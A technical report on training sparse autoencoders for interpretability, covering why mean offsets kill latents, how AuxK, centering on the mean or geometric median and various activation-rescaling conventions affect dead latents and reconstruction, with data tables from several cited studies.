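The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. A typical token lies about ‖σ‖ from the mean, so signals have a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.

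When N tokens pass through the SAE, the signal can lift the latent above zero on any of them. The largest of N normal draws is about C standard deviations above the mean, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z. C grows slowly with N, from about 3.72 for 10,000 tokens to 4.26 for 100,000 and 4.75 for a million.

A latent is dead if even this largest signal cannot make up for its shift, which means that its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing both sides by the standard deviation of the shifts, ‖μ‖/√d, turns this threshold into −C/γ, so

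P(dead-by-ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

For a mean offset of a given norm, the damage doesn't depend on the number of coordinates or on how the offset is distributed over them. One coordinate with a mean of 1,000 does the same damage as ten with means of 316.

For TopK, the bar is higher than zero. When γ is large, the shifts differ between latents by far more than any signal, so nearly the same k latents win on every token. The bar is then the shift that only k of the n latents exceed, which is t_k standard deviations above zero, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Replacing zero with this bar gives

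P(dead-by-TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is about 2.42. The formulas then give these shares of dead latents at initialization:

| γ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column counts every latent that misses the top 64, including those that are never positive. In the limit, the same 64 of the SAE's 8,192 latents fire on every input and the others never fire.

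The 3% estimate at γ = 1 is poor because the derivation sets the bar from the shifts alone, while the signals at that γ vary as much as the shifts do. Pre-activations therefore have √2 times the spread of the shifts, which raises the bar by the same factor. Replacing t_k with √2 · t_k in the formula gives about 20%. At γ = 8 the corresponding factor, √(1 + 1/γ²), raises the bar by less than 1%. This fits the synthetic tests by Simon and colleagues, who found the TopK formula accurate above a γ of about 3.

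### How well γ predicts death in real models

Those synthetic tests used activations built from 100 known directions in 50 dimensions, with five directions active in each sample and a constant added to one coordinate. Increasing the constant always increased the share of dead latents, and the ReLU formula closely matched the measured rates. Changing the spread of the data while holding the offset fixed produced the same curves, which is good evidence that the share of dead latents depends on the ratio of offset to spread.

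They then measured γ and the death rate at initialization in 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. With no fitted parameters, the rank correlation with γ was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK. A rank correlation tests only whether layers with a higher γ have more dead latents, so it is a weaker check than the match between curves in the synthetic data. But γ takes little compute to measure, and it ranks layers from very different models roughly by death rate.

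For some models, γ is informative only if each token is normalized first. In DINOv3-7B, a large vision model, skipping this step reverses the within-model correlation between γ and latent death, to −0.61.

The ReLU formula also predicts too many deaths in some layers. In ESM3 and a smaller protein model, ESM2-650M, layers with γ between about 5 and 15 have 5–15% fewer dead-by-ReLU latents than predicted. This is because the signals have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 tokens is typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.26 under a normal distribution. The formula therefore predicts that a latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead, but a few unusual tokens make it fire. Replacing 4.26 with 8 in the formula lowers the predicted share of dead latents at γ = 8 from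 30% to 16%.

The formula's accuracy varies with excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution. The formula is accurate to within 1% when the average excess kurtosis over coordinates is near zero, but overpredicts by 5–9% when it is above 0.5. Simon and colleagues therefore treat Φ(−C/γ) as an upper bound. A latent that activates only on a handful of extreme tokens counts as alive, but it may not be much use for interpreting ordinary text.

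### Why training repairs the damage slowly

The decoder bias b can in principle solve the whole problem, because the encoder receives x − b and every shift is zero once b equals μ. Experiments on synthetic data tested how long this takes. With γ at 5 or below, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to μ within 200,000 steps. At γ = 20, it had covered about 90% after two million steps. At 30 and above, it had covered only 50–70%, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

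Dead-by-TopK latents recover much sooner, within about 200,000 steps at γ = 20. They get no gradient either, but the latents selected in the top k do. Those selected latents first grow until they can reconstruct the mean offset, and then their activations shrink. This lowers the activation needed to enter the top k, so other latents are selected.

Dead-by-ReLU latents can revive only after the bias changes. A training run with the bias frozen and everything else trained confirmed this. Dead-by-TopK latents revived almost as before, but the pre-activations of dead-by-ReLU latents did not change at all during the run.

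The bias is slow partly because of how it enters the SAE. On a coordinate with the value 1,000, changing an encoder weight by 0.001 changes the pre-activation by 1, while changing the bias by 0.001 moves the reconstruction by only 0.001. Latents can therefore learn a large offset with tiny changes to their weights, but the bias has to move the full length of the offset. The same asymmetry appeared with SignSGD, an optimizer that changes every parameter by the same amount at each step. At γ = 20, latents learned to reconstruct the offset within a few thousand steps, whatever its size. After a million steps, the bias had covered about 60% of an offset of length 10 and had barely moved toward offsets of length 200 or more.

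The latents learn faster than the bias, and once they reconstruct the offset, little error is left to push the bias toward it, which slows the bias further. With the latents frozen and only the bias training, the bias reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

γ determines how many latents start out dead, and the absolute length of μ determines how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and the SAEs for both start with about 98% of their latents dead. But μ has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, the share of dead latents had fallen to 83% for the ESM3 layer but was still 98% for AlphaFold3.

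A rough calculation shows why the bias barely learns AlphaFold3's mean offset. Adam changes each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried on real models, 100,000 steps can move one coordinate of the bias by at most about 100. If a few coordinates hold most of an offset of 80,000, the bias can cover only a tiny fraction of it. Measured after 100,000 steps, the bias had captured less than 0.3% of the mean in AlphaFold3, in a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in a layer of ESM3.

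### What AuxK does and does not fix

AuxK is the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents. They flag a latent as dead if it has not fired for a long time, typically 10 million tokens. For each token, they use the flagged latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the main SAE. They multiply the squared error of this second reconstruction by a small coefficient, such as 1/32, and add it to the training loss. This gives flagged latents a gradient and adds about 10% to the computation.

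Simon and colleagues apply a ReLU before this second reconstruction, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient. AuxK also doesn't help such latents indirectly by speeding up the bias, which moved toward μ at about the same rate with and without AuxK at every γ they tested.

AuxK nevertheless reduces the number of dead-by-ReLU latents by preventing new ones. When the winning latents shrink and the TopK threshold drops, some active latents overshoot and fall below zero, which is called collateral death. This hardly occurs at γ = 2. At γ = 20, there are half as many new dead-by-ReLU latents as revived dead-by-TopK latents, and at γ = 30 there are nearly as many. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, dead-by-TopK latents fell by 79 percentage points while dead-by-ReLU latents rose by 76. AuxK helps prevent this by giving latents near the threshold enough gradient to stay above zero.

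That makes a large difference when γ is between about 10 and 20, where collateral deaths are much of the problem. When γ is 30 or higher, AuxK can't prevent collateral deaths, and most dead-by-ReLU latents were dead from the start anyway.

These results are consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that AuxK removed almost all dead latents by the end of training. They had already started the bias near the center of the data and scaled every activation to unit length, so there was no large offset for AuxK to overcome. Their work also shows that latents can die from causes other than an offset. Up to 90% of the latents in a large GPT-2 SAE died when it was trained without AuxK and without starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With both measures, only 7% were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE.

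Ghost gradients, an older method for reviving dead latents, also fail when offsets are large. They give a dead latent an artificial gradient that scales with the exponential of its pre-activation. For the latent at −10 in the example above, that factor is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. Simon and colleagues suspect this scaling is why the method helps so little, but they have not confirmed it.

### An offset can also kill latents during training

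The formulas describe a random, untrained SAE. Norton (2026) reports in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* that a large offset can also kill latents that start out alive. Norton trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 activations, which had a γ of 0.904, and varied the offset by shifting every activation along the mean direction. A latent counted as dead if it never fired on 400,000 held-out tokens. The last column shows the ReLU formula's value at initialization for the same γ and number of tokens.

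| Offset relative to GPT-2's own | γ | Dead after training | Formula at initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0 | 0.0% | 0% |
| 1× | 0.9 | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 2× | 1.8 | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| 4× | 3.6 | 83.7% | 10% |
| 8× | 7.2 | 99.1% | 26% |

Deaths at initialization cannot explain these numbers, since the ReLU formula gives at most 50% dead latents. Norton found that at the two largest offsets, most latents that ended up dead were alive at the start, and most deaths happened by step 50.

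A mean offset may kill latents by amplifying the effect of encoder updates. If training changes a latent's encoder row by δ, its pre-activation changes by δ·μ + δ·(x − μ), and the first term is the same for every token. In the example with a coordinate near 1,000, a single Adam step at a learning rate of 0.001 can move the latent's pre-activation by about 1 on every token, which is as much as the signal typically varies. A few such steps in the wrong direction can push the pre-activation below zero on all tokens.

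The experiment has a confound because Norton kept the overall size of the activations constant. A larger offset therefore left less variation, which made the sparsity penalty stronger relative to that variation. When Norton repeated the runs with an adjusted penalty, and then with none, more latents still died at eight times GPT-2's offset than at its original offset, but the share of dead latents no longer rose with every increase. Without a penalty, many latents died even at the original offset, which Norton could not explain. The runs were also short and used no revival method. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly clear that a larger offset kills more latents.

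GPT-2's natural offset can also kill latents if the learning rate is high. At a learning rate of 0.003, 40.7% of latents died on the unaltered activations, and 0.5% died after Norton subtracted the mean. Centering does not protect against every bad setting. Simon and colleagues trained a centered ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 that had no dead latents at the start, but a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of its latents.

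### What centering changes

Centering removes the shift w·μ, so every latent starts with a pre-activation that varies around zero. At initialization, this reduced the share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, without any auxiliary loss.

The benefit of centering lasts through training. In layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, standard training ended with about 75% of latents dead. With AuxK, the share levelled off at about 25%, and with centering it stayed near zero throughout. Scaling each activation to a fixed length after LayerNorm left about 20% dead. Centering also makes the choice of learning rate matter less. On synthetic data with γ = 40, centering kept dead latents below 6% at learning rates spanning a factor of 100. Without centering, more than 84% were dead at all but the highest rate, with or without AuxK.

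On GPT-2 and Pythia, centering makes little difference to the trained SAE. At initialization, 32.7% of latents were dead in the last GPT-2 layer tested and 10.3% in one layer of Pythia-410M. Centering removed all of these dead latents, but training also revives them when the offset is small. SAEs could be trained without dead latents on every language model tested. People who work only with such models could easily conclude that centering is optional.

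Simon and colleagues tested whether the extra latents left by a lower death rate represented anything, using 187 biological concepts from SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins. They counted a concept as captured if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the fraction of a latent's detections that are correct with the fraction of true cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1. All these SAEs read layer 24 of ESM3 and used 16 active latents.

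| Number of latents | Concepts captured, standard | Concepts captured, centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered SAE captures more concepts than the largest standard one. Quadrupling the size of the standard SAE adds only 12 concepts, while centering adds 39 at the smallest size and 54 at the largest. If roughly three quarters of the latents in the largest standard SAE are dead, as in the training runs on the same layer, it has about as many live latents as the smallest centered SAE has in total. It still captures 27 fewer concepts, so its live latents are probably less useful as well as fewer.

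Centering also raised monosemanticity scores. A latent scores high when the inputs that activate it most strongly resemble one another according to a separate model. On ESM3, centering doubled the number of latents with scores above 0.5. About 5,000 of the 8,192 latents in the centered SAE had nonzero scores, compared with about 1,500 in the standard one. On DINOv3, most latents in the centered SAE had meaningful scores, while almost none in the standard SAE did. The separate model for ESM3 was ESM2, an earlier protein model, so the comparison may partly reflect patterns that both models share. The concept counts are more convincing because they rely on human annotations.

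Synthetic data allow the most direct test, because the true directions are known. With γ = 40, the average cosine between a true direction and its closest latent was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. Reconstruction error was about ten times lower with centering.

Centering also helps ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, although the results are harder to interpret because sparsity can change at the same time. With JumpReLU on DINOv2-L, centering cut the share of dead latents from 62.8% to zero while keeping L0 near its target. On AlphaFold3 the share also fell to zero, but with more than 640 active latents per token instead of the intended 64, and an SAE can easily avoid dead latents when it isn't sparse.

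Because centering leaves the variance as uneven as before, 73% of latents on Evo1 are still dead at initialization after it.

### The mean can be the wrong center

Simon and colleagues center on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all tokens, rather than the mean. The mean minimizes the total squared distance, so a few extreme tokens can pull it far from the rest.

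In the five-token example from the start of the report, token A's massive activation of 100 pulls the mean to (10, 20, 0, 0), while the geometric median is about (10, 0.37, 0, 0). For the four ordinary tokens, the important quantity is the ratio of their shared offset to their own variation of √2 ≈ 1.4. Without centering, the offset is 10 and the ratio is 7.1. Subtracting the mean removes that offset but gives all four tokens a −20 in coordinate 2, which doubles the ratio to 14.1. Subtracting the geometric median reduces the ratio to about 0.26.

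The same thing happens in real models. In 15 of the 19 that Simon and colleagues tested, the mean and the geometric median were close, and choosing between them made no difference. In the other four, a few extreme tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. The table gives the share of dead latents at initialization, in the layer of each model where the choice mattered most.

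| Model | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, centering on the mean was worse than not centering at all. Anyone who tried it on one of these models could reasonably have concluded that centering does not work. The geometric median is the safer default, and estimating it takes few tokens (the authors used 500).

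### Where to put the correction

To handle the offset, Bricken and colleagues set the decoder bias to the geometric median in 2023. Gao and colleagues later did the same, and Simon and colleagues recommend it.

Delisle and Tan instead subtract the mean μ of their five million training activations while the SAE runs, start all biases at zero, and add μ back to the output. If the encoder also subtracts the decoder bias b, as theirs does, this is equivalent to starting the decoder bias at μ, because the total correction is μ + b and training adjusts it exactly as it would adjust that bias. The only advantage of starting the bias at μ is that it saves a step when the SAE is in use.

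The equivalence fails in SAEs that add b only at the output. Setting b to μ then corrects the reconstruction, but the encoder still receives uncentered activations, so its pre-activations are still shifted by Eμ. Setting the encoder bias c to −Eμ removes this shift, since Ex − Eμ = E(x − μ). OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, the guide to an open-source training library whose encoder has this form, recommends setting the decoder bias to the geometric median and the encoder bias from the average pre-activation.

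This version is more fragile because it is exact only for the initial encoder. If training changes a row by δ, a shift of δ·μ returns, and training must then adjust the encoder bias to cancel it. Subtracting μ from the activations themselves prevents this shift however the encoder weights change. Since latents died so quickly in Norton's runs, this is a good reason to prefer subtraction when the offset is large.

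Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe a different recipe, used by Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Circuits Updates*. The decoder bias starts at zero, and the encoder does not subtract it. The team runs a sample of data through the untrained encoder and sets each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of the data, where m is the number of latents. With a million latents, each fires on 1% of tokens, so about 10,000 latents fire on each token before training makes the code sparser. With fewer than 10,000 latents, the target would exceed 100%, so the recipe is clearly meant for large SAEs.

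Matching a firing rate removes the shift without computing μ, because a latent with a shift of −10 gets a bias about 10 higher than it would need without the shift. The method also corrects for differences in spread between latents, which centering does not. But it has the same weakness as any correction in the encoder bias, and the decoder bias still has to learn the offset for the output.

The recipe also rescales the dataset by a constant so that activations have an average length of √n, where n is the number of coordinates. This limits how long μ can be. A small penalty on latents that don't fire gives them a gradient even when their pre-activations are negative, which AuxK fails to do. Conerly and colleagues call the penalty extremely helpful against dead latents and think the encoder-bias setting is important too, but they did not test every choice separately. Their experience therefore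 shows that starting the decoder bias at zero can work alongside these other choices, but not that it is harmless by itself.

### Will the bias learn the mean by itself?

In *Training SAEs*, Stevens treats centering as unnecessary and recommends starting the decoder bias at zero, since the SAE can learn the mean through that bias.

This is sound for many language models. When γ is below about 5, the bias in the synthetic experiments nearly reached μ within 200,000 steps, and GPT-2 and Pythia SAEs end up much the same with or without centering. Stevens also scales the data to an average length of √d. Multiplying all activations by one constant leaves γ unchanged, so just as many latents start out dead, but the bias has less distance to cover. With 768 coordinates, the length of μ is then at most about 28. At a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam needs at least 92,000 steps to cover that distance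 if the offset is all in one coordinate, and about 3,300 if it is spread evenly. Both are feasible, though the first would take up most of a typical training run.

The advice fails when the offset is large. At γ = 20, two million steps were not enough to revive every latent, and at γ = 30 most were still dead. Real training runs are usually shorter. Gao and colleagues found that the learning rate of the bias could vary enormously with little effect on quality, but they initialized the bias at the geometric median, so it needed almost no further training.

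Leaving the bias at zero gains very little, even where that advice is right. Estimating a geometric median takes a few hundred tokens and adds no computation when the SAE is in use, while a zero bias risks losing most of the latents if γ turns out to be high.

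## Rescaling activation norms

Centering shifts the activations without changing their scale. Lieberum and colleagues note that activation norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. Most training recipes therefore also rescale the activations. Multiplying the whole dataset by one constant only changes the units, while dividing each token's activation by its own norm also changes how much each token counts in training.

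### What depends on the scale

Suppose all activations grow by a factor of s, and the SAE's latents and biases grow with them. The squared error then grows by a factor of s² and an L1 penalty by a factor of s, while an L0 penalty stays the same. To keep the same balance between accuracy and sparsity, the coefficient λ has to grow by a factor of s for L1 and s² for L0. If one layer's activations have ten times the norm of another's, the same L1 coefficient is effectively ten times weaker on that layer, and the same L0 coefficient is a hundred times weaker.

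The shrinkage formula from the start of the report gives the same result for a single latent. A latent that should have activation a ends up at a − λ/2. With λ = 5, an activation of 100 shrinks by 2.5%, an activation of 10 shrinks by 25%, and any activation below 2.5 becomes zero.

A TopK SAE has no λ, and rescaling the data leaves its best encoder and decoder matrices unchanged because the latents grow with the input. Its biases also have to grow with the input, so the decoder bias learns a mean offset faster on activations with smaller norms. Gradient clipping depends on the scale too, because the gradients of the encoder and decoder matrices grow with s² while the clipping threshold stays fixed (Conerly and colleagues clip to a norm of 1).

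The threshold and bandwidth of a JumpReLU SAE are also in the units of the activations. The bandwidth is the width of the window around the threshold in which the substitute gradient is nonzero. Lieberum and colleagues start their thresholds at 0.001 and use a bandwidth of 0.001, on activations with an average squared norm of 1. Conerly and colleagues' 2025 recipe starts the thresholds at about 1.1 and uses a bandwidth of 2, on activations with an average norm of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 coordinates, √d is 48, so Lieberum and colleagues' bandwidth converts to about 0.05 in Conerly and colleagues' units, which is still smaller than theirs by a factor of about 40. Conerly and colleagues also pass the substitute gradient to all parameters, whereas Lieberum and colleagues pass it only to the thresholds.

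The scale of the activations can also change how the sparsity penalty behaves. The 2025 recipe adds a penalty of λ·tanh(4a) for each latent, where a is the latent's activation times the norm of its decoder vector. The tanh term is close to 4a when a is small and levels off near 1 once a exceeds about 0.5. On activations of norm √d, nearly every latent that fires receives almost the full penalty, so the total roughly counts active latents. If 64 perpendicular latents contributed equally to an activation of norm 1, each would have a = 0.125. The penalty is almost proportional to a in that range, so it would behave like L1 and cause shrinkage.

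### Conventions for a single scalar

Published recipes scale activations in slightly different ways. Conerly and colleagues multiply the dataset by a single constant so that the average norm is √d. Their stated aim is for λ to mean the same thing across transformers of different sizes. They described this method in April 2024 and kept it in January 2025. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a constant that makes the average squared norm equal to d. The two definitions agree only if every token has the same norm, but the paper refers readers to the April description for details, so the procedure may have been the same. Lieberum and colleagues make the average squared norm 1.

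A few extreme tokens are enough to separate the average norm from the root mean square norm. If 99 tokens have norm 100 and one has norm 3,000, the average norm is 129. The average squared norm is 99,900, so the root mean square is 316.

| Convention | Scalar | Ordinary tokens | Extreme token | Ordinary tokens if the extreme one were absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average norm √d | 0.496 | 49.6 | 1,488 | 64 |
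| Average squared norm d | 0.202 | 20.2 | 607 | 64 |
| Average squared norm 1 | 0.00316 | 0.316 | 9.5 | 1 |

If a latent should supply a tenth of an ordinary token's length, and the L1 penalty uses λ = 5, the value in both of Anthropic's 2024 descriptions, then without the extreme token its activation should be 6.4 and shrinks to 3.9. With one extreme token in a hundred and the average-norm convention, it should be 5.0 and shrinks to 2.5. With the same extreme token and the squared-norm convention, it should be 2.0, which is below the cutoff of 2.5, so the latent never fires on ordinary tokens. Under the third convention, with the L0 penalty that Lieberum and colleagues use, squared errors on ordinary tokens shrink to a tenth, so the same λ is ten times as strong for them. Lieberum and colleagues avoid much of this problem by leaving start, end and padding tokens out of the training data.

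The scalar also depends on context length when the extreme token is the first of every context. With the same two norms, the root mean square is 283 for contexts of 128 tokens and 120 for contexts of 2,049, so ordinary tokens are 2.4 times as long after rescaling in the second case. The average norm changes less, from 123 to 101. Using the median norm would avoid the problem, because a few extreme tokens barely change it, but none of these recipes uses it.

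The effect can be larger in a real model. A rough calculation from the errors that Delisle and Tan report for Qwen-2.5-7B gives a root mean square distance from the mean of about 2,000, while ordinary tokens are only about 300 from the mean. Dividing centered activations by the root mean square would leave ordinary tokens at about a seventh of the intended length.

A well-chosen scalar removes arbitrary differences in units, but it doesn't make λ fully comparable across activations, because some need more latents than others. Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on small transformers, all with the same normalization and λ = 5. On average, 39 latents fired per token for the MLP of a one-layer model, 70 for an MLP in a four-layer model and 33 for the residual stream of a four-layer model.

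Multiplying the activations by a single scalar scales the error and the variance by the same factor, so FVU stays the same. It also leaves γ and PC1's share of the variance unchanged, so it can't solve the problems they measure. Delisle and Tan have some direct evidence of this from crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations from one set of latents. Scale matters more than usual in crosscoders because the set with larger activation norms dominates the combined error. But giving each set its own output scale made no useful difference to reproducibility. Of the 50 latents that contributed most to reconstruction, only 2–3% had a close match in a crosscoder trained from another seed, about the same as with a shared scale.

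### Folding the scalar into the weights

After training, the scalar can go into the SAE's own parameters, so that users can feed it raw activations. In the notation used earlier, an SAE trained on sx computes

z = f(E(sx − b) + c)

and reconstructs sx as Dz + b. Dividing this by s gives a reconstruction of x:

x̂ = (D/s)z + b/s

We can rewrite the encoder's input in the same way, since E(sx − b) = sE(x − b/s). An SAE with encoder matrix sE, encoder bias c, decoder matrix D/s and decoder bias b/s therefore produces the same latents from raw activations.

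This version gives the decoder directions a length of 1/s if they had length 1 in training. The alternative is to leave both matrices alone and divide the latents by s:

E′ = E, c′ = c/s, D′ = D, b′ = b/s

The latent activations are then in the units of the original model. This works for ReLU and TopK because dividing every score by the same positive number changes neither its sign nor its rank. JumpReLU thresholds must also be divided by s, and so must the fixed threshold that BatchTopK uses after training. With the third scalar in the table, a threshold of 0.001 becomes 0.316. Without this step, the threshold would be 316 times too low, and many weak latents would fire when they should not.

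Lieberum and colleagues rescale their trained parameters for this reason, and they also fold the decoder bias subtraction into the encoder bias. Because E′(x − b′) + c′ = E′x + (c′ − E′b′), the new encoder bias is c′ − E′b′. A quick way to check any folding is to run the original SAE on scaled activations and the folded one on raw activations. The same latents should fire, and FVU should match up to rounding error.

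A similar rescaling handles decoder directions of different lengths. Conerly and colleagues stopped fixing these directions at unit length and instead multiplied each latent's L1 penalty by the length of its direction, a change they considered their most important since *Towards Monosemanticity*. After training, they multiply each latent's encoder row and encoder bias by that length and divide its decoder direction by it. This makes activations comparable between latents without changing the reconstruction. With JumpReLU, the threshold must also be multiplied by that length.

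### Dividing each token by its own norm

Gao and colleagues normalize every token separately. For a token x, let m be the average of its d coordinates and **1** the vector whose entries are all 1. The SAE's input is

u = (x − m**1**) / ‖x − m**1**‖

and the training error is measured on u as well. Unlike the mean offset μ, the average m runs over the coordinates of one token. LayerNorm, the normalization step in GPT-2 and many other transformers, gives √d·u before it applies its learned multipliers and biases. RMSNorm, a common replacement, skips the subtraction of m.

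Rescaling mainly changes how much each token contributes to the loss. In the example with 100 tokens, suppose the SAE makes an error of 10% of each token's length. On raw activations, the extreme token adds 300² = 90,000 to the squared error and the other 99 together add 9,900, so the extreme token accounts for 90% of the total. After scaling each token to length 1, every token adds 0.01 and the extreme token accounts for 1%.

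A drawback of normalizing each token is that two tokens with the same direction and different norms become identical. Latent activations then measure fractions of a token's norm, so an activation of 0.3 corresponds to 30 units on an ordinary token with norm 100 and 900 units on an extreme token with norm 3,000. This affects which texts rank highest when a researcher sorts examples by activation. The evaluator also has to save what the normalization removed and restore it before returning the reconstruction to the model.

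| Method | Information removed from the SAE's input | Numbers needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar | None | One for the whole dataset, or none after folding |
| Division by the norm, or RMSNorm | The token's norm | One per token |
| Subtraction of the coordinate mean and division by the norm, or LayerNorm | The token's coordinate mean and norm | Two per token |
| Normalized loss on raw activations | None | None |

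These per-token numbers can't be folded into the weights, because they depend on the input. Anyone who uses such an SAE has to repeat the normalization exactly. If they feed in raw activations of norm 100 instead, a decoder bias learned on activations of norm 1 removes only about a hundredth of the mean offset, and the encoder may pick quite different latents with no visible error.

The saved norm can also carry much of the signal. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between a token's norm and its position along PC1. An SAE that receives the norm separately therefore gets most of the information about PC1 without having to encode it.

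### Normalized losses and the model's own normalization

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains one SAE on activations from several layers, choosing for each token the layer with the greatest estimated influence on the next-token prediction. A single scalar could not remove the differences in scale between those layers, so the method normalizes each token's activation vector separately. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and saves both numbers to undo the step later. The training loss then divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its input.

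After the first step, the division in the loss has almost no effect. A vector whose coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 always has a squared length of d, so the loss is the ordinary squared error divided by a constant. Zeng and colleagues normalized the activations for every method they compared, so we can't tell from their results what normalization contributes.

On raw activations, the same loss would have a real effect:

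‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² = ‖x/‖x‖ − x̂/‖x‖‖²

The right-hand side is the squared error after dividing both vectors by the token's norm. This loss therefore weights tokens as normalizing the inputs does, but the encoder still receives the norm and nothing has to be saved. Its denominator includes the mean offset, however, so it has the same weak baseline as a score divided by E‖x‖².

Another option is to record activations after one of the model's own normalization layers. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds 64% of the variance in the last layer's output but only 6% after the final normalization. Equalizing the norms probably accounts for much of the drop, since a few tokens can't dominate the variance when all tokens have similar norms. The learned multipliers may also contribute, because they can shrink individual coordinates.

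If the reconstruction replaces the normalized vector at the same point in the model, no extra numbers are needed, but the SAE then describes only what the next component reads. The residual stream keeps the original norm, which determines how much later additions change its direction. Adding a vector of length 10 can rotate an activation of norm 100 by about 6 degrees, but one of norm 3,000 by only about 0.2 degrees. Putting the reconstruction back into the residual stream requires reversing the learned multipliers and biases and restoring the saved norm, plus the coordinate mean for LayerNorm.

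### Effects on reconstruction

Delisle and Tan compared two kinds of per-token normalization with their standard TopK SAEs, which use activations that are centered but not rescaled. "Unit norm" divides each centered activation by its norm. "Coordinate norm" subtracts the coordinate mean before dividing. All the SAEs used 64 active latents, and the normalized ones also saved one or two numbers per token. The figures are averages over three seeds, measured after undoing the normalization.

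| Model | Preprocessing | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Standard | 0.00435 | 0.137 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | Unit norm | 0.00440 | 0.138 | 4.129 |
| GPT-2 | Coordinate norm | 0.00441 | 0.138 | 4.129 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 0.00907 | 0.221 | 3.196 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Unit norm | 0.00908 | 0.222 | 3.193 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Coordinate norm | 0.00909 | 0.222 | 3.201 |
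| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 0.0440 | 0.198 | 3.042 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Coordinate norm | 0.0434 | 0.195 | 3.038 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Standard | 0.00040 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Coordinate norm | 0.00059 | 0.474 | 2.656 |

Normalization makes little difference in the first three models. In Qwen, content FVU rises by almost half and the loss by 0.15 nats, despite the two extra numbers. Delisle and Tan report no unit-norm run for Qwen, so we can't separate the effect of the division from that of the subtraction using the table. The division is more likely the cause, since subtracting the coordinate mean changes only one direction out of 3,584.

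The extreme tokens offer a plausible explanation. By the same rough calculation as before, they lie about 15,000 from the mean in Qwen. The standard SAE's error outside PC1 is about 145 on these tokens, or 1% of their distance from the mean, and about 34 on ordinary tokens, or 12% of theirs. Once every token has length 1, an extreme token's squared error is therefore less than a hundredth of an ordinary token's. Training then does very little to reduce the errors on extreme tokens, and undoing the normalization multiplies those errors by about 15,000. In GPT-2, the standard SAE's error outside PC1 is smaller on large-norm tokens than on ordinary ones even in the original units, so giving large-norm tokens less weight should do less harm.

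The higher loss suggests that the damage in Qwen isn't just an artifact of how FVU weights tokens. The extreme tokens often serve as attention sinks, so errors there could affect tokens throughout the text. Per-token normalization is a reasonable choice for studying ordinary tokens, but reconstructions fed back into the model may need to be more accurate on the extreme ones.

### Effects on dead latents

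Normalizing each token's activation vector can't revive latents that are dead at initialization because of a mean offset. Simon and colleagues point out that, with biases at zero, dividing the vector by its norm divides all the token's pre-activations by the same positive number. The same latents are still positive and the same k are still largest, so the same latents stay dead.

Subtracting the coordinate mean helps only if the offset is spread evenly over the coordinates. It removes the offset entirely if all coordinates have the same offset. But if one coordinate out of 1,000 has the value 1,000 and the rest are near zero, the mean is 1, so subtracting it reduces the large value to 999 and removes only a thousandth of the offset's squared length.

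Per-token normalization changes the measured γ. In DINOv3-7B, it raises γ by a median factor of 5.3 across layers, with a maximum of 16.9. The median factor is 2.5 in GPT-2 and only 1.1 in ESM3, whose tokens already have similar norms. These increases mean only that tokens with large norms no longer obscure the offset, not that normalization makes it more harmful.

In training, however, LayerNorm with each token scaled to length √d cut the share of dead latents on ESM3 from about 75% to about 20%. This is probably because the mean can then be no longer than √d, so the decoder bias has a much shorter distance to move. In AlphaFold3, which has 384 coordinates, the limit would be about 20, down from 80,000. A single scalar might have worked about as well on ESM3, where the norms are already similar, but Simon and colleagues don't report that comparison.

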